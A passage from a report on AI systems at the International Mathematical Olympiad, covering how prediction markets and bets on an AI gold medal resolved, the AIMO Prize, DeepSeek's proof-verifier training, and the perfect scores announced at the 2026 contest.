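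Kalshi had a smaller contract with an even harder condition. Its summary includes the line "Outcome verified from IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets", which, read literally, requires verification from both. Because the committee was inactive, this suggested the contract would resolve to "no" whatever happened at the olympiad.

### The AIMO Prize

XTX Markets launched the AIMO Prize on 27 November 2023, according to the prize's *Updates*. Its advisers include Tao and Gowers. Buzzard and de Moura, two of the people behind the Grand Challenge, joined them in April 2024. Polymarket's rules named two sources, the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize.

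The AIMO Prize has set aside $5 million of its $10 million fund as a grand prize for the first AI model that enters an approved competition and "attains a performance equivalent to an IMO gold medal". The model must be publicly shared. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores could not win the money because the companies had used unreleased models and had not entered an approved competition.

Smaller progress prizes reward easier work. The first, in 2024, used problems below IMO difficulty, and teams had to publish their code, methods, data and model parameters to collect the money. A team called Numina beat 1,160 others and won $131,072, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). Tao presented the award on 20 July 2024 at the olympiad in Bath. Five days later, Google DeepMind announced its silver-level score, achieved on much harder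 problems with a system that nobody outside the company could download.

Most of the first year's pool was reserved for a team that could solve 47 of the 50 problems, and would roll over if nobody did. About $794,000 was left after the ordinary prizes. Deleted User 968128 (2025), a member of the Lean forum, reported in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* that by December 2025 the prize for the same target had doubled to $1,589,248 and the leading entry had reached 38. Entrants had to work within limits on model size, so the contest was a poor measure of what the largest models could do.

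The grand prize appears to have remained unclaimed in the summer of 2026. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an announcement from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, reports that the 2026 competition drew over 4,000 teams and awarded over $2.5 million. That total would have been much larger if it had included the $5 million grand prize. In June, the AIMO Prize (2026) opened a new contest with six IMO-style problems and expert marking of proofs. The contest is restricted to models from three fully open families.

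At one point, traders on Manifold's *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won* gave a 52% chance that XTX Markets would announce a winner before 2026, while Metaculus users gave a 17% chance of a win in 2025. The Manifold market had only 21 traders, who seem to have been forecasting more whether some AI would reach gold than whether a public model would enter the right competition and win.

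### A better score and a lower price

Polymarket opened a contract for 2026 with the same two sources. According to Struct, Yes traded at 82 cents in June 2026, before that year's olympiad. AI systems scored full marks in July. In August, Polymarket's page *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* listed Yes at 15 cents in one place and 22 cents in another.

This makes no sense as a forecast of AI ability. The June buyers were probably betting on the contract's title rather than its rules. After systems had earned perfect scores and the contract still hadn't paid, it could pay only if somebody won the AIMO grand prize by December or Polymarket interpreted its rules generously.

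The market was also tiny. Only about $6,000 had been traded in total by June and $10,014 by August, so a handful of people could set the price. In June, one trader repeatedly bought No at 18 cents, spending less than $4 each time. By August those contracts were worth more than four times as much.

People paid 82 cents for Yes when the outcome of the 2025 contract was already public. Either they hadn't read the rules or they thought Polymarket would apply them differently the second time.

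### Models the public could use

The closest decision was on Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), because its rules required "credible evidence" that people outside the developer's company "had been able to run it and produce the solutions". The creator resolved the market as "no" on 29 July 2025, citing the MathArena tests, in which no public model came near gold.

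A trader asked why Huang and Yang's result did not count. On the market's wording alone, there was a good case for resolving it yes, because Huang and Yang were outsiders, Gemini 2.5 Pro had been public before the exam, and they had obtained five complete solutions from it.

The creator answered that they had given the model hints. People who know the solutions can steer a model towards them, even unintentionally, and the creator had said months earlier that the market was meant to keep information about the exam from reaching the model. As an extreme case, the creator half-jokingly described a prompt that contains the solution and asks the model to repeat it.

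The creator also described a test that would change the verdict. If someone's prompting method reached gold on the 2025 problems, and the same method with the same models then reached gold or came close at the 2026 IMO, every Yes bettor would receive twice what they would have won. The creator called this outcome "extraordinarily unlikely".

Resolving the market to No was reasonable on the evidence of 29 July, but the creator was too confident in that verdict. Huang and Yang's method later worked without the hints, and also on a university contest whose problems they could not have seen. That contest was not the 2026 IMO, so the result does not trigger the refund, but it is the kind of generalisation the creator doubted. A trader had asked for a little more time before the market closed, and waiting would have done no harm.

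Manifold's *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026?* had looser rules. The model could become publicly available after the exam and could use "arbitrary scaffolding", meaning any program built around it. An older exam also counted if the developers said it was not in the training data. The market's price was 91% in early December 2025, after a result from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The market's creator thought the result very likely counted, unless DeepSeek had trained on practice questions modelled on the 2025 exam.

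Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, which also covered only the 2025 contest, had no condition about access. It described a gold medal score as "top ~50 human performance", but 72 students won gold that year, so a gold medal score might not have met that description. The two AI systems scored 35 and only 26 students scored higher, so the systems tied for 27th place and met both criteria.

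### Metaculus after the gold

Question 6728 did not resolve in July 2025 because neither system that won gold was open-source. By November, its median forecast had moved from 21 June to 28 August 2026. The median for a publicly available language model moved further, from 10 January to 24 July 2026. Both dates moved later as the July contest passed without a winner that clearly qualified.

The November forecast for question 6728 still put a quarter of its probability on dates up to 15 July 2025, the first day of that year's exam. Some of this probably came from old forecasts that users hadn't revised. But some users may have expected Metaculus to backdate the answer if an open model later solved the same exam. The 2025 problems remained the most recent until July 2026, so developers of open models had a year to try them.

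A related Metaculus question, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), asked about the olympiad in informatics, a programming contest for school students. Metaculus settled it with the date 3 February 2025, months after the 2024 contest. The community prediction was still 28 November 2025 at that point, so here too the crowd had expected the milestone later than it came.

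When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts from its 2022 tournament, it counted July 2025 as the date of an AI gold, without waiting for an open model.

### Bets between individuals

The bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* used most of the terms of question 6728 but reversed the clause that kept that question unresolved, so azsantosk would "win even if the AI is closed-source". azsantosk won the bet against Vassar on those terms in July 2025. Mowshowitz, whom they had chosen to settle any dispute, could hardly have ruled against azsantosk, since he wrote that week that both companies had models with "gold medal performances".

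Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had made a broader bet against fast progress. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they bet at even odds that no more than one of seven events would happen before 2026. The events included a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator and a gold medal "for the IMO Grand Challenge". AI had passed 90% on MATH by the end of 2024, so one more event would probably lose them the bet.

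The Grand Challenge required open-source systems, so on a strict reading the July results might not count, but Barnett was not relying on that. He had already written that he and Besiroglu would very likely lose, because his timelines were too long and he had not noticed that simply extending past trends pointed to a loss. Manifold's traders gave them an 8% chance of winning.

The table lists the main cases, with the latest known price or forecast where there was no recorded verdict.

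| Question or bet | Deciding clause | Verdict or latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky–Christiano wager on gold (Christiano) | Either man acknowledges success | Yes |
| Christiano's "hardest problem" forecast | Problem 3 in 2024, problem 6 in 2025 | Did not happen |
| Gold at the 2025 contest (Manifold) | Gold score within the time limit, reported within a month | Conditions met |
| Model public before the exam (Manifold) | Outsiders can run it and produce the solutions | No |
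| Public language model before 2026 (Manifold) | Access may come after the exam | 91% for yes, December 2025 |
| Any AI gold in 2025 (Struct) | Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize shows a winner | Last trades at 99.9 cents for No |
| Any AI gold in 2026 (Polymarket) | The same two sources | 15–22% for yes, August 2026 |
| Metaculus question 6728 (qumeric) | The system must be open-source | Open in November 2025, median August 2026 |
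| Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | Year of an AI gold | July 2025 |
| azsantosk against Vassar | Closed-source systems count | azsantosk won on the terms |

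## August 2025 to December 2026: open models, perfect scores and the forecasts of them

After OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 points in July 2025, two milestones remained at the olympiad: full marks and a gold-level score from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a gold-level score from such a model in November 2025. By the end of July 2026, at least three companies had reported full marks at the next contest, held that month.

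### How DeepSeek trained a model to mark proofs

DeepSeek's model solved problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO and failed on problem 6, like the systems of that July. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training in far more detail than OpenAI or Google DeepMind had given about theirs. In June 2025, Terence Tao had doubted that anyone could hire enough people to mark the proofs such training would need. DeepSeek trained a language model, the verifier, to do most of the marking.

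The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems from contests on the forum Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of the solutions, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error. The verifier had to list each proof's faults and predict its score, and its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted score and the mathematicians' score.

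This reward did not depend on whether the faults the verifier reported were real. If a proof divides by zero in its tenth line, a verifier that misses this mistake but reports a nonexistent one in the third line still gives the proof the correct score of 0 and receives the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults in a report were real and justified the score. When they made the verifier's reward depend on this judgement too, the average quality of its reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

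The model that writes the proofs, the generator, also had to mark its own work. Its reward, for an answer in the required format, was

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the generator gave itself, and *m* is the quality of its self-criticism. The table shows the rewards when *m* is 1.

| Proof | Generator's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
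| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | Minor gaps | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | Complete | 0.50 |
| Fatal error | Fatal error | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Complete | 0.00 |

Under this reward, a model gets nothing for claiming that a worthless proof is correct, a little for admitting the error, and the most for fixing it.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new marked proofs to learn from. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each proof many times and kept a criticism only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human markers entirely.

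On the hardest problems, the finished model began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the reports from its checks, and wrote a revised proof for every pair, producing 512 new proofs. It stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 of its checks.

Repeated checking catches subtle errors. If a single check has only a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But requiring a proof to pass every check can also reject many correct proofs. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a correct proof passes all 64 only 4% of the time, and with a 1% chance it passes 53% of the time. The method therefore needs a verifier that rarely reports faults that don't exist, which was the purpose of the meta-verifier.

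As in Huang and Yang's pipeline, the checks are not really independent, because one model wrote the proofs and marked them. DeepSeek had mathematicians mark the final proofs, but it arranged the marking itself, as OpenAI had. The 2025 exam was also a weaker test than a new one would have been, because it had been public for four months and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published solutions to the five problems that DeepSeek's model solved. Memory is still unlikely to explain the whole result, since the model also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90, and it did not solve problem 6 even though human solutions to that problem were public too.

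By November, an open-weight model had matched the best unreleased models of July, and that delay was the most useful fact for forecasters. Because the model was open, it was also a serious candidate for Metaculus question 6728.

### Forecasts of full marks

Soon after the 2025 contest, some people expected an AI system to get full marks. The headline of TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) added "but probably for the last time". Five students had scored 42, the maximum, that year. If any student did so again, an AI system would also need 42 to avoid being outscored, so the headline was close to a forecast of a perfect AI score in 2026. Google DeepMind was aiming for a perfect score, according to *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*, a news report from the same month.

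Going from five solved problems to a perfect score of 42 means solving all six without a mistake. In February 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Deep Think, given enough computation, scored up to 90% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 problems modelled on complete olympiad papers. If the model had an independent 90% chance on each problem of a new exam, it would solve all six with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. If it were certain to solve four problems and had a 70% chance on each of the other two, its average would still be 90%, but its chance of solving all six would be 49%. More than one developer could try, so by February there was a good case, based on public evidence, for putting the chance of some AI system scoring 42 at better than even.

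In April 2026, traders on a stricter Manifold question, *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?*, put the probability at 43%. The model had to be open-weight and work without internet access, within the contestants' time limit. It could use Lean, run in parallel and rely on surrounding software that was not open.

Some commenters on the market's page relied on outdated results. One account, marked as a bot, estimated 20–25% because it believed that AlphaProof's 28 points were the best result of 2025. It then noticed that this score was from 2024 and that three systems, including DeepSeek's open model, had since reached about 35. "The gap to a perfect score is 1 unsolved problem, not 3," it wrote, raising its estimate from 22% to 32%. Another commenter argued for No by citing the 39.2% that DeepSeek-V3, a much older model, had scored on a short-answer contest. The commenter also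 estimated that open models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones, although DeepSeek had just caught up in four.

### An exam without a gap

In July 2025, Evan Chen wrote on his blog, vEnhance, that readers would "have to wait" to see how models did on problems harder than that year's five accessible ones but easier than its very hard sixth. The 2026 exam, held in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, had more problems of that difficulty.

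A typical contestant solved problems 1 and 4 but got at most one point on each of problems 2, 3 and 6, according to the medians in Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. Strong contestants could still solve the hard problems. Ten people on three teams got full marks on problem 6, of whom five were Chinese (team scoreboards of the IMO, 2026), four were American (the IMO's page for the United States) and one was British (the British Mathematical Olympiad's list). Only six people in the 2025 contest had solved that year's problem 6. Seven of the 18 contestants on those three 2026 teams solved problem 3, which seems to have been the hardest that year.

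So the last 7 points were easier to get in 2026 than in 2025, at least for people. But the exam as a whole was harder, since the gold cutoff fell from 35 to 29. A perfect score in 2026 is therefore good evidence that a system could solve problems of medium difficulty, which the 2025 exam lacked, but it doesn't show that the system could have solved problem 6 from 2025, whose answer was 2,112 tiles.

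### Full marks in Shanghai

Two Chinese companies, Xiaohongshu and Huawei, announced perfect scores of 42 in the week the contest ended. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) described them as the first AI laboratories to announce their scores. Xiaohongshu, a social network company known in English as RedNote, got its score with dots-note-3.0, and Huawei with Celia. The journalist Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 was still in beta and was the lightest of a family of three. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

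The companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu told AFP that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. It said its model was the first large language model to get a perfect score under official judging.

Dots-note-3.0 read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金 创新解法惊艳全场* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In the article, two gold medallists from China's national olympiad praised the solutions as concise and elegant. The article also singled out an unusual argument by induction on problem 3. By contrast, AlphaProof produced a long case analysis in 2024, and OpenAI published notes in 2025 that often left out verbs.

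Much less is public about how the systems reached full marks. 机器之心 credited the first official perfect score to a self-correction mechanism in an August 2026 headline, *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制*. That fits with Huang and Yang's pipeline and DeepSeek's training, which both had a model check its own proofs for faults and repair them.

Any system that scores 42 points has solved every problem on the paper, including the hardest, however "hardest" is defined. Christiano had given a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and it happened in 2026.

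### Scores from outside the contest

Within days, people were getting full marks from models that had not entered. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI. He wrote on LinkedIn that all four scored 42 and that AI had "officially moved well past IMO math". AFP did not report who marked the proofs, so these scores are hard to judge on their own.

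A test by Anthropic is much better documented. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports that the model wrote four independent solutions to each problem without tools. A language model drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and the company checked it against published solutions. Three other models then marked all 24 proofs and had to agree before a proof counted as correct. All 24 passed. Human experts also marked the first solution to each problem and gave each 7 points.

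Anthropic addressed the complaint about best-of-n by counting every solution and choosing in advance which ones the experts would see. If the model had only a 90% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would succeed on all 24 attempts just 8% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this calculation implies, because four attempts at the same problem are not independent tests. The conditions were uniform with one small exception, when a solution ran past the 256,000-token limit and Anthropic had the model try again with less thinking.

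Cline, a company whose software runs AI models as coding agents, looked for the cheapest way to reach a gold-medal score. It tested eight models and kept the best score from several attempts at each problem. Two language models marked the proofs with the authorship hidden, and a third settled disagreements.

| System | Points | Who marked the solutions | Which attempts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
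| Dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu | The official submission |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | Three AI models, and people for six proofs | All four per problem |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Cline) | 42 | AI models | Best of several per problem |
| Claude Fable 5 (Cline) | 41 | AI models | Best of several per problem |
| Kimi K3 (Cline) | 35 | AI models | Best of several per problem |
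| DeepSeek V4 Flash (Cline) | 30 | AI models | Best of several per problem |

Kimi K3 is the Moonshot model that scored 42 in Das's test, so changes in the set-up or the marking made a difference of up to 7 points. That matters most for the result in Cline's title, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, cleared the gold cutoff by one point, in a run that cost 12 cents. It solved only three problems completely, for 21 points, and earned the other nine points in partial credit on the three hard ones. Slightly stricter marking on two of those problems would have left it with silver. Under the Grand Challenge's rules, which gave no partial credit, it would have scored 21, below the silver cutoff of 23.

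Even so, the change in a year was large. In July 2025, the best public model that Balunovic and colleagues tested scored 13 points, at a cost of over $100. Cline now forecasts that language models running on a phone will solve the 2027 olympiad problems.

### What official grading answered

The 2025 results had suffered from a lack of agreed rules. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* objected that there were "no formal agreements or regulations" for AI participation. In 2026 the companies had a common starting point, a deadline and a place to send their solutions. Under these arrangements, the main objection to OpenAI's 35 points, that the company had hired the markers, does not apply to dots-note-3.0. The arrangements also ruled out spending months adjusting a system after seeing the exam, which a reader could still suspect DeepSeek of doing.

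A deadline limits elapsed time but not the amount of computation, and the ban on human intervention is only as effective as its supervision. Coordinators cannot tell from the finished proofs how much computation was used or whether anyone intervened.

Official grading also did not end selective reporting. The companies announced their own scores, and AFP expected others to follow "in the coming days", but a laboratory with a disappointing score had no evident reason to announce it. This would matter much more if only two official entrants had achieved perfect scores, but Anthropic also got one four times in a row from a model it was about to sell.

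Xiaohongshu promised to release its model, which the contest rules did not require. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that the company did so on 14 August, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. It has 280 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. Because the model is public, outsiders can test how well it solves new problems. Google had at first offered the olympiad version of Deep Think to a group of trusted testers, according to *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*.

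The release date also matters for Manifold's 43% market, which was due to close on 31 July. By then a model had scored 42 and its developer had promised to open it, but nobody could download it for another two weeks. Under the market's rules the model "must be open-weight", but there is no date by which the weights have to be public. The rules also require the contestants' time limit, while AFP mentions only a specified time limit. A strict reading of the rules favours No, and a generous one favours Yes. The traders' 43% forecast would have a log loss of 1.2 bits if the answer is Yes and 0.8 bits if it is No, so the answer hardly affects how good their forecast looks.
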